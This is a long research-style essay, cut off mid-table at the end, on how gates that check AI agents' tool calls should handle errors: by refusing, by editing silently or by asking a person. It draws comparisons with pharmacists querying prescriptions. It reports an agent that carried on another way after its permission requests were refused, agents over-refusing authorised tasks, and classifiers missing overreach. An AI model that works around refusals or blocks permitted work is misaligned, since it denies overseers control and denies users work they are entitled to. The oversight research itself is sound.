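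To pass, an agent had to make the right tool calls and give a correct answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure safety separately from completion. Across six models, the gate raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt changed the score by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the gate did better for every model. No condition tested refusals without explanations. The gate and the grader were both Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gate's feedback may have matched the grader's criteria unusually well, although the grader agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

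Four-fifths of the original failures remained failures. A person might have been able to fix some of them after reading the agent's attempts and the gate's feedback, but the experiment didn't test this.

The results for computer-use agents in *OSGuard* are more disappointing. In each of its 45 tasks, the request is harmless but the easiest way to carry it out does damage. For example, when a user asks to clear their YouTube history, the agent could appear to succeed by deleting the browser's entire history, including other sites. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 tasks safely and 17 with damage. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the gate and up to two retries, it again completed 28 safely, did damage in 15 and reached the retry limit in 2.

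The gate turned one damaging run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. These mixed results probably reflect poor detection by the gate more than the agent's failure to respond to feedback. When the researchers tested gates on single actions from tasks of this kind, the best scored only 0.48 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the "allowed", "unrelated" and "unsafe" labels. If a gate doesn't recognise that deleting unrelated history is a mistake, it can't explain the mistake to the agent.

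### Refusing compared with guessing

Suppose a coding agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Before the edit arrives, someone inserts a line near the top. Software that locates the edit by line number then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a silent failure. In a clean failure, the software makes no change and the agent receives an error.

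A clean failure is easier to fix than a silent one because the agent learns about the problem at once, the file is intact, and the agent only has to issue a better edit. After a silent failure, the agent must first notice that something is wrong, trace it to an edit that appeared to work, and undo the damage. If a test fails ten steps later, the agent may look for the fault in whatever it wrote last.

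Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted it 99.1 per cent of the time. Edits that quoted the code they were meant to replace were never applied in the wrong place, as long as the software required a unique match. If the quoted code had changed too much, the edit failed.

Software can also accept an imperfect match and apply the edit to the most similar passage. This resembles a gate that silently repairs an agent's call using its best guess. After Althoubi disturbed the files, such software silently misplaced 2.3 per cent of simple edits and placed the rest correctly. It misplaced 39.3 per cent of edits with several parts, each of which quoted less code. A gate that repairs simple calls reliably may therefore still make many errors on complicated ones.

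Althoubi also built a cautious version, which refuses unless one passage is a close match and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 per cent of the disturbed simple edits, while the version that guesses applied 98 per cent.

Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of failure. Let $c$ be the cost of a refused edit and $L$ the cost of a misplaced one. Guessing costs about $0.023L$ per edit and refusing costs about $0.49c$, so refusing is cheaper when

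$$L > \frac{0.49}{0.023}\,c \approx 21c$$

For code with thorough tests, a misplaced edit might do only a few times as much harm as a refused one, and guessing would be reasonable. For a bank transfer, a mistake could do thousands of times as much harm as a refusal. The calculation also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Althoubi classes refusals as recoverable but did not measure how often agents recover. If they often give up, $c$ is much larger than it would be if a refusal only led to one more attempt.

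To avoid many needless refusals of shell commands, Althoubi suggests that the gate block a command only if its syntax is broken or the program doesn't exist. In tests, these two checks caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. If the only problem is an unfamiliar option, the gate would issue a warning and let the command run. About 7 per cent of valid commands would trigger such a warning.

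### Repairs that the agents never received

Sankar and colleagues used records from the LEANGUARD experiment to test whether editing a call's arguments could replace sending the call back. They replayed 1,613 refusals and found that argument values caused 252 of them, or 16 per cent. The rest needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all, so even perfect edits to the arguments could not have helped.

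For those 252, a program searched for an edit that satisfied two conditions:

$$\exists x' \in C:\ \mathrm{EditOK}(x, x') \land D(x') = \text{allow}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's original arguments, $x'$ is the edited arguments and $C$ is a finite list of candidates. EditOK is a rule about which edits preserve the user's intent, and $D$ is the gate's decision. The program found a repair in 88 cases, typically in 2 milliseconds. For each repair, it also produced a proof that the policy allowed the edited call.

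This is the closest these experiments come to a checked edit, and it improves on the older theory of edit automata, which had no condition about what the user wanted. But the proof is only as good as the definition of EditOK. In 64 of the repairs, the program redirected a refund to the original payment method, which few customers would mind. In 18, it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. A customer who planned to use a certificate might prefer to keep the old flight. LEANGUARD accepts a customer's confirmation only for the exact arguments the customer saw, which would be a good rule for any gate that edits calls.

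No agent received a repair, because the search ran after the conversations had ended. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the call the search had found on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many of the repairs were right, but agents that found the repair may also have been handling the rest of the task better. Editing might help most in the other 66 cases, where the agent missed an allowed call that a program could find almost instantly. We don't know how many of those tasks would have succeeded with an edit.

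### Changing the agent's reasoning instead of its call

A gate that checks tool calls can't help an agent that is too cautious to make any. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that look risky but are authorised with tasks that look routine but are forbidden. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5 per cent of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7 per cent of the authorised ones.

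In Yang and colleagues' thought correction method, the agent writes a short passage of reasoning before each call. A second language model can rewrite the passage, and the agent then chooses its call based on the new version. For example, if the agent writes that it must refuse to publish a document, the second model might change this to say that the user has authorised publication and the agent should go ahead.

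Across ten combinations of models and agent software, the method raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points, with gains in all ten. Safety on the forbidden tasks rose by an average of 5.4 points and held steady or improved in eight of the ten. GPT-5.5 completed 57.8 per cent of the authorised tasks, about twice as many as before, with no loss of safety on the routine-looking forbidden ones. But GPT-5.5's safety fell from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent over the whole benchmark, which also includes plainly harmless and plainly harmful tasks.

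The agent apparently isn't told about the correction, since the new passage replaces the agent's own and the instructions stay the same. Thought correction therefore silently edits the agent's reasoning, although the agent still chooses the call. This may cause less confusion than the edited email in the LangChain case, because the agent's next call follows from the reasoning in its record. But anyone who later reads the record to find out why the agent acted will find reasons that another model wrote.

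Yang and colleagues also tried GuardAgent, which writes a small program to check tool calls. With it, GPT-5.5 completed only 18.2 per cent of the authorised tasks, fewer than with no gate, and behaved safely in 99.9 per cent of the forbidden ones. When a language model without special training rewrote the reasoning, the figures were 46.7 and 87.6 per cent, so this rewriting made the agent more likely to act in both kinds of task. The trained corrector did better on both measures, but it had learned from tasks built on the same principle as the test, so it might not do as well with an ordinary slip such as a refund in cents.

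None of these experiments compares a silent edit, a disclosed edit and a refusal with reasons under the same gate. Sankar and colleagues kept the gate the same and varied whether it gave a reason, and Zhao and colleagues varied what the feedback contained. Thought correction and GuardAgent differ in both the checking software and what it does to the agent. No one has yet measured whether an agent told "the refund ran with 89.00, not 8,900" pays more customers correctly than one that is refused and has to try again.

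## What does it cost to stop and ask a person?

When a gate edits a refund from 8,900 to 89.00, the customer gets the money within seconds. If it asks an employee instead, the customer has to wait, and the employee has to interrupt other work to answer. If most of the questions are unnecessary, the employee may also stop reading them carefully. These problems are the main argument for editing without asking. Pharmacists and doctors have dealt with them for decades, and people who supervise AI agents now do too.

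### How long pharmacists wait for an answer

In 2002 and 2003, staff at 22 American primary care practices each spent two weeks logging the calls in which a pharmacy asked about a prescription. They recorded 567 calls, or 2.6 per practice per working day. The most common reasons were that the insurer had to authorise the drug in advance (37 per cent), that the drug was not on the insurer's list (26 per cent), and that the dose was unclear or missing (21 per cent).

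The practices resolved 62 per cent of the problems on the day of the call, including 69 per cent of clinical questions and 58 per cent of administrative ones. The rest waited at least overnight, including some clinical questions about drugs that patients needed quickly. Six of 21 questions about antibacterial drugs and 16 of 43 about narcotics had to wait.

Amending the prescriptions would not have prevented all of this waiting, because a pharmacist can't authorise a drug on the insurer's behalf, just as a gate can't grant an agent a permission that only the principal can give. The figure for clinical questions is therefore the better guide to the downsides of asking. It is still crude, because a question that arrived at closing time and was answered the next morning counts as unresolved, and nobody checked whether the delays harmed patients.

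Questions to hospital emergency departments are more often about the prescription itself. Edwards, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacy Calls for Prescription Clarification at an Academic Emergency Department*, classified 1,278 calls about patients who had recently gone home. Of these, 47.7 per cent were about the directions for use, 14.2 per cent about insurance or cost, and 13.4 per cent about the dose. Carleton (2026), in *Check Twice, Send Once*, summarises a longer count from the same Arizona department of 2,714 requests between October 2015 and February 2024. That is about 27 a month, although staff may not have recorded every call.

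The researchers judged 63.4 per cent of those requests potentially preventable. For example, pharmacists were nearly three times as likely to query the dose for a child as for an adult under 65, probably because children's doses often depend on weight. The researchers suggest writing the weight on the prescription, so that the pharmacist can check the dose without calling. An operator could reduce a gate's questions in the same way. If the refund tool required the agent to list the returned items, the gate could often check the amount against the order without asking a person.

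The way a question is sent can also affect how often it gets an answer. *Communication Breakdown* (Pharmacy Times, 2017) describes a 14-day study of five independent pharmacies by two Connecticut researchers, in which 141 prescriptions needed clarification, about two per pharmacy per day. Phone calls resolved 80 per cent of the problems and faxes 55 per cent. Pharmacists may have used faxes for different kinds of problem, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the fax. But a fax can sit unread, and if the reply is unclear, the pharmacist has to start again. An approval request sent to a shared inbox has the same drawbacks.

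Physicians handled only 24 per cent of the pharmacies' contacts with doctors' offices. Medical assistants or clerical staff handled 58 per cent, and nurses 18 per cent. A pharmacist who calls the prescriber therefore often reaches someone else, who may have to find the prescriber or may answer without knowing the patient. A rule like North Carolina's, which requires the pharmacist to speak to the practitioner directly, avoids answers from staff who don't know the patient but probably makes the wait longer.

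### A warning that doctors could not easily dismiss

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that two Philadelphia hospitals ran in 2006 and 2007. The trial concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. The researchers divided nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, into two groups.

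In one group, a clinician who ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other got a pop-up that blocked the order. To get past it, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was the hospital's normal practice.

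The block changed prescribing far more than the phone call did. After 57.2 per cent of the 194 blocks, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 cases in the phone-call group. The ten-minute limit may understate the effect of the phone calls, since a pharmacist who rang an hour later could still have changed the doctor's mind. The block's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but it was still larger than that of the phone calls at the end.

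The university's ethics board initially rejected the trial because, according to Penn Medicine, it thought the block was so obviously better that giving some patients only the phone call would be unethical. About six months into the trial, the board ended it early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as preventive treatment.

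About one in thirteen of the 52 patients affected by the blocks went without a drug they should have had, though their records showed no resulting infection or clot. The researchers did not establish whether the block prevented enough bleeding to justify the delays.

The trial is strong evidence that stopping an order can do harm, but weaker evidence for editing without asking. If pharmacists had silently removed one of the two drugs from every such order, patients who needed both would still have missed one, and their doctors would not have seen a pop-up. Part of the problem was probably that doctors could not easily confirm they wanted both drugs. Penn Medicine describes the override as "deliberately inconvenient". A gate that asks an employee about a refund should make it as easy to confirm the agent's amount as to change it.

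### Doctors override most alerts

Most warnings in prescribing software are much easier to dismiss, and doctors usually dismiss them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of the alerts on average, and between 55.4 and 95.7 per cent in individual studies. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported an average of 90 per cent.

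Many alerts concern interactions the doctor already knows about and plans to monitor, so a high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, so a hospital can't tell from its override rate alone whether its alerts are useless or its doctors have stopped reading them.

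Alerts can be worth having even if doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. If each alert takes a few seconds and one in five improves an order, a hospital may reasonably accept the four that don't.

How people respond to an alert depends heavily on how firm it is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2 per cent, and reminders 1.0 per cent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so firmness does not explain the whole difference. Still, the 52,146 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions. An oversight layer that asks people questions of such low value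 will mostly teach them to click through.

### Users approve nearly every prompt

In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97 per cent if that many commands were safe, so the figure doesn't prove inattention. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do disagree with it when they have something substantial to judge.

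To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier, a language model that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

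The testers worked in an artificial environment, where none of their own databases were at risk. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, where they also know which commands are normal. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. But even at three times the 13.6 per cent catch rate, developers would still miss most dangerous commands.

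A low catch rate makes human attention expensive. If a share $d$ of commands is dangerous and the reviewer catches a share $h$ of those, the number of prompts the reviewer has to answer for each catch is

$$\frac{1}{d \times h}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At the testers' average rate, a reviewer would answer about 7,400 prompts per catch, which would take about ten hours at five seconds each. At the 5 per cent rate, each catch would take 20,000 prompts and about 28 hours. This is why a gate should ask only about calls that are unusually likely to be wrong. Raising $d$, the dangerous share of the commands reviewed, from one in 1,000 to one in 20 would cut the ten hours to about 12 minutes, even if the reviewer became no more attentive.

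Human reviewers looked better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

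| Group | Share of the seven excessive actions blocked (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Approved each action | 60% |
| Automated review | 54% |
| Set standing rules | 40% |

The people who approved each action did at least as well as the automated review. They answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to get tired, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. People may review actions well when problems are common and prompts are few, but poorly in the conditions where most developers see permission prompts.

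In Yan's third group, fewer questions did not lead to better answers. Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time, counting the time spent setting them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. When prompted, they approved more of the excessive actions than the people who had been asked about everything. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. Fatigue can't explain this, but perhaps setting the rules made participants feel already protected.

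Studies of people's everyday habits fit the fatigue explanation better. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers take this as a sign of habit rather than justified trust, though they can't rule out that reviewers had learned the agents were reliable.

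The most serious problem with asking too many questions is that users turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it could permit anything written in that file.

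Users who stop approving each action may still watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision works better for mistakes that unfold over several steps than for a single irreversible call, which is over before anyone can interrupt.

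### Asking the agent instead of a person

Auto mode still stops faulty calls, but it sends most of them back to the agent. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude gets a reason and can try something else without waiting for the user, who can approve the blocked call later from a list. This is a query to the agent, like the refusals Sankar and colleagues tested, and it mostly takes time and computing.

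Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Used alone, it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. The second stage reasons at more length about the calls the first one flagged, which cut the rate to 0.4 per cent. In a session with 1,000 harmless calls, about four would come back to the agent needlessly, whereas a person asked about every call would have to answer 1,000 needless questions.

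The extra reasoning also let more dangerous calls through. The full classifier missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

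Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode should therefore be compared with how people actually answer prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, though, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

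A classifier can also lack facts that a person would have. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares the permission checkers in three coding agents. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tool outputs. The one in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool outputs and can look things up. As the title indicates, checking improves with an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. Asking the user one clear question at the start of a task might therefore replace several later ones.

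Sending a call back causes little trouble only if the agent can find the answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and Claude picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier blocks the call because the job might belong to somebody else. As with the two Bobs, only the user may be able to say which one was meant. Claude Code allows for this by returning to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

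An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several permission requests, only for the agent to carry on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A user in this position has to watch the agent as well as answer its questions, so refusing the requests hasn't saved any attention.

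### When nobody is there to answer

Developers often run agents unattended, for example in a nightly job. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an unattended Claude Code run starts in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another. Manual mode asks the most questions, and there may be nobody to answer them. What happens to an unanswered question depends on how the developer has set up the run.

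| Situation | What happens to a call that needs approval |
|---|---|
| A user is present | The call waits for the user |
| Unattended, with a program that handles permission requests | The call waits for that program |
| Unattended, with no such program | The call does not run |
| Unattended, with permission prompts turned off | The call does not run, and Claude learns that nobody can approve it and that it should not try again |

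In the second case, the program might forward the question to an employee's phone, and the run could wait until the employee wakes up. To prevent this, a developer can turn prompts off with a setting that Anthropic recommends for scheduled jobs. The setting also removes the tools Claude would use to ask a person something. Claude continues with whatever it can do, and a run that produces structured output ends with a list of the denied calls.

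Anthropic has changed what happens when the classifier keeps blocking actions in an unattended run. Claude Code originally ended the run once it reached the limit on blocks. Anthropic says that now the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. This can keep a few false alarms from wasting a night's work, but Claude may then build on a step that never happened.

Suppose the shop's support agent proposes the refund of 8,900 at two in the morning, in a run with prompts turned off, and the gate denies the call because its rules require a person's approval. A well-designed agent would tell the customer that staff will check the amount, and an employee would find the refund on the list of denied calls the next day. A silent edit would have paid 89.00 at once and saved the customer a few hours' wait. If the denied call would have renewed a security certificate that expires at three, the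 website could be down by the time anyone reads the list.

A morning list has an advantage over prompts during the night, because the employee can look at all the denied calls together, with the order records open. But if the list has 200 entries and nearly all are harmless, the employee is likely to treat it the way Claude Code users treat their prompts.

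## Do prescribers and agents learn from errors that someone else corrects?

The main long-term argument for asking about an error instead of quietly fixing it is that whoever made the error can learn from it. A question that takes an employee five minutes to answer is much easier to justify if the answer stops the same error from returning every week. The argument assumes that whoever made the error hears about it, remembers it and acts differently next time.

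### Doctors often don't hear about their errors

Pharmacists at two hospitals in Greater Manchester recorded 200 errors by 52 junior doctors and loaded them into MyPrescribe, a website where doctors can look up their own prescribing mistakes. For *A Technological Innovation to Reduce Prescribing Errors Based on Implementation Intentions* (2017), Keyworth, Hart and colleagues interviewed 15 junior doctors who had tried it. The doctors said that a colleague on another shift often corrected their errors with little or no explanation. One said, "I won't know, and I'll probably make that mistake in the future." Another pointed out that doctors may prescribe for a patient they don't know and never see again, so they can't find out about an error unless someone mentions it.

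Prescribers can miss feedback on their errors partly because they are hard to trace. At a London hospital organisation that used paper charts, staff could identify the prescriber for only about 10 per cent of inpatient orders, as Reynolds, Jheeta and colleagues (2016) report in *Improving feedback on junior doctors' prescribing errors*. If a pharmacist found an error and couldn't easily reach the doctor who had made it, any available doctor corrected the order. Although the pharmacist had asked before changing anything, the doctor who made the error learned no more than if the pharmacist had changed the order silently. Similarly, when a gate stops an agent's action and asks an employee about it, the answer may not reach the agent.

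Electronic prescribing systems normally record who wrote each order, but they don't ensure that anyone tells the prescriber about an error. In *Learning from electronic prescribing errors* (2022), Chu, Kumar and colleagues surveyed junior doctors at three English hospitals that had used such a system since 2016. Of the 25 who responded, 17 said they did not always hear about their errors, and 21 said any feedback was unplanned. Only 28 per cent of those invited responded, and doctors who felt badly informed may have been more likely to do so. But 22 of the 25 wanted to know about every error they made, so embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

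### What happened when doctors got feedback

Three projects gave junior doctors more feedback and then counted their errors. Reynolds and colleagues gave new doctors name stamps, encouraged pharmacists to discuss individual errors promptly and without blame, and emailed a prescribing tip every fortnight. A second hospital in the same organisation started later and served as a comparison.

In *Can targeted feedback on junior doctors' prescribing reduce prescribing errors on discharge?*, Sheikh, Adeniji and Curtis describe a project on the respiratory wards in Portsmouth. Every month, each doctor and their education supervisor received a confidential report on the doctor's discharge prescriptions, with an offer to discuss the details with the ward pharmacist.

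The most thorough feedback went to 88 interns (first-year doctors) at two Australian hospitals. In *Can a novel constructivist theory-informed feedback intervention reduce prescribing errors?*, Coombes, Donovan and colleagues (2023) audited at least 30 of each intern's orders. A pharmacist or clinical pharmacologist then spent 30 to 45 minutes with the intern, comparing the audit with the intern's self-assessment and agreeing on a plan.

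| Project | Before or at the start | Afterwards | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and colleagues | 14.8% of orders had an error | 15.4% | Rose from 12.7% to 15.5% |
| Sheikh and colleagues, first group | 70% of discharge prescriptions had an error | 34% | None described |
| Sheikh and colleagues, second group | 54% | 20% | None described |
| Coombes and colleagues | 0.48 errors per order (median intern) | 0.30 | None |

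Reynolds and colleagues found no significant change in the London project, the only one of the three with a comparison group. After allowing for earlier trends and for the second hospital, they estimated that the error rate had fallen by about 4 percentage points. The uncertainty was roughly 12 points in either direction, so the true effect could have been a large improvement or a moderate deterioration. This result should lower confidence in the other two projects, but it is too imprecise to show that feedback doesn't work.

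The feedback may also have reached too few doctors to make much difference. The stamps raised the share of orders with a legible name to only 52 per cent. Only around half of the pharmacists attended a training session, and nobody counted how many errors they discussed with the doctor responsible. If the stamps let pharmacists trace the doctor for 40 more errors in every 100, and they discussed half of these with the doctor, there would be 20 more conversations for every 100 errors. If one in four of those conversations prevented one later error, the error rate would fall from 15 per cent to about 14.3 per cent, which is too small a change for a project of this size to detect.

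The Portsmouth figures are impressive, but new doctors on a ward would probably make fewer errors after a few months anyway, as they got to know its drugs and paperwork. The second group started at 54 per cent, well above the 34 per cent the first group had reached, so much of what the first group learned apparently left the ward with them.

The Australian results have the same weakness, since Coombes and colleagues compared each intern's first three weeks on a ward with the eighth week onwards. Their finding that all five groups of interns that year arrived on the wards with similar error rates bears more directly on asking. The later groups had already spent months in other departments, where pharmacists contacted them about errors in the usual way. This routine contact therefore seems to have taught them little, although they may have learned things in surgery that didn't help in internal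 medicine.

A pharmacist who calls about a dose is trying to get one prescription right, and the doctor can agree to the change in a few seconds and go back to work. The Australian sessions took place away from the ward, covered dozens of orders and ended with a plan, so their results don't show what ordinary calls achieve. No study here compares doctors who got calls about their errors with doctors whose pharmacists corrected similar errors silently.

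Prescribers can get structured feedback without having their prescriptions stopped. A pharmacist could correct minor errors immediately and review them with the doctor at the end of the month. Similarly, an operator could let a gate fix date formats and use a weekly summary of the fixes to improve the agent's instructions. If learning is the only reason to stop and ask, a delayed report may achieve it with fewer interruptions.

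### Relying on the checker

A doctor may know the right dose and still not check what they prescribed, because a pharmacist will. Telling the doctor about past errors doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse by showing how reliably the pharmacist catches them.

For *Perspectives of healthcare professionals in Qatar on causes of medication errors*, Stewart, Thomas and colleagues (2018) held focus groups with 54 people at Qatar's main hospital provider, including 18 pharmacists and 10 doctors. Participants described doctors who relied on pharmacists to correct their errors and became complacent. One pharmacist said that most physicians make an error and "wait for the pharmacist to correct it". The quote is one profession's complaint about another, and nobody measured whether the doctors checked less. In London, a junior doctor told Reynolds and colleagues that feedback "makes you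 feel safe" because someone seems to check every error. That doctor may have been complacent or just a well-supported beginner.

Asking might discourage reliance on corrections better than amending does, because each call takes some of the doctor's time and so gives them a reason to check first. This is plausible but untested. It is also less likely to work on an agent, which has no personal time to lose when a gate sends an action back.

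There is some evidence that AI agents check less when they share a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

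With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 and 5 points for the two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on one task therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

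In the transcripts, the teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it, which may explain why they did worse on the sepsis task. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender task. The language model that labelled the sepsis transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

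Requiring another agent to approve each piece of code did not reliably help, even when the reviewer was told to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams did better when one coding agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a written safety specification.

These teams had no gate, and the basic team had no reviewer. The agents seem to have neglected the finished program because each was given only part of it. The experiment shows that agents can check less when responsibility is divided, so they might also check less if they knew about a gate. An operator could test this by giving the same agent the same refunds with and without a sentence in its instructions saying that a gate corrects wrong amounts.

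### Where an agent could keep a correction

A doctor who remembers a correction can use it with the next patient. An agent can keep a correction in the record of the current session, in stored notes or instructions, or in the model itself after further training.

Within a session, a refusal with a reason stays in the record, and agents sometimes use it to recover. But the model doesn't change, and the next customer's session starts with a new record, so the agent is as likely as before to send an amount in cents. The Portsmouth wards had a similar problem each time a new group of doctors arrived.

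A stored note, such as "The refund tool takes whole units, not cents" in the agent's instructions, can carry the correction to later sessions. An agent can write such a note only if it knows about the error, so the gate must either disclose its edit or refuse the action. A developer can write one even after a silent edit, as long as the gate keeps a log and somebody reads it.

The safety specification in *Aligning AI Teams* is some evidence that written instructions change what agents do. The manager agent wrote it before dividing up the sepsis task, and every coding agent received a copy. The specification alone raised the share of cases caught by about 15 points compared with the basic team. But the agents didn't test their program more often, and Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the specification made them more cautious in their individual decisions. The manager wrote it from the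 task description, not from past mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents use notes about earlier corrections.

Notes can also preserve a bad correction. An agent that follows the note "divide refund amounts by 100" after already converting the amount would convert it twice. A note that states which unit the tool expects is safer, because the agent can check the amount against it. Putting the unit in the tool's own description is safer still, because every agent that uses the tool will read it there.

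Further training changes the model, so a correction, whether right or wrong, reaches every session that uses the new version. A lesson that a doctor learns from a pharmacist's call helps only that doctor's patients.

### What a learner takes from a replaced action

Researchers have studied this kind of learning for years in reinforcement learning, where a program (the learner) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to higher rewards. The learner can do damage while it is still experimenting, so Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a "shield" between the learner and its environment. If the learner proposes an unsafe action $a$, the shield runs a safe action $a'$ instead.

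In one of their examples, a learner controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it can let in two litres per second. The shield won't let the learner open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, so the tank can't overflow, whatever the learner chooses.

After a replacement, the software has to decide what to store for the learner to learn from. The environment has given a reward $r$ for $a'$, but the learner proposed $a$. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options. Leaving out the situation before and after the action, and writing $p$ for a penalty, the first three are

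$$(a,\ r) \qquad (a,\ r - p) \qquad (a',\ r)$$

The fourth stores both the second and the third.

Suppose a learner issues refunds and can send each amount in cents or in whole units. Whole units are correct and earn a reward of 1. The shield converts any amount in cents to whole units, so those refunds also turn out right and earn 1. The penalty is 2. The learner keeps an estimate of how good each action is, starting at 0, and ends up choosing the action with the higher estimate. If it tries both actions many times, its estimates will settle at these values:

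| Stored after a replacement | Estimate for cents | Estimate for whole units | What the learner sends if the shield is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
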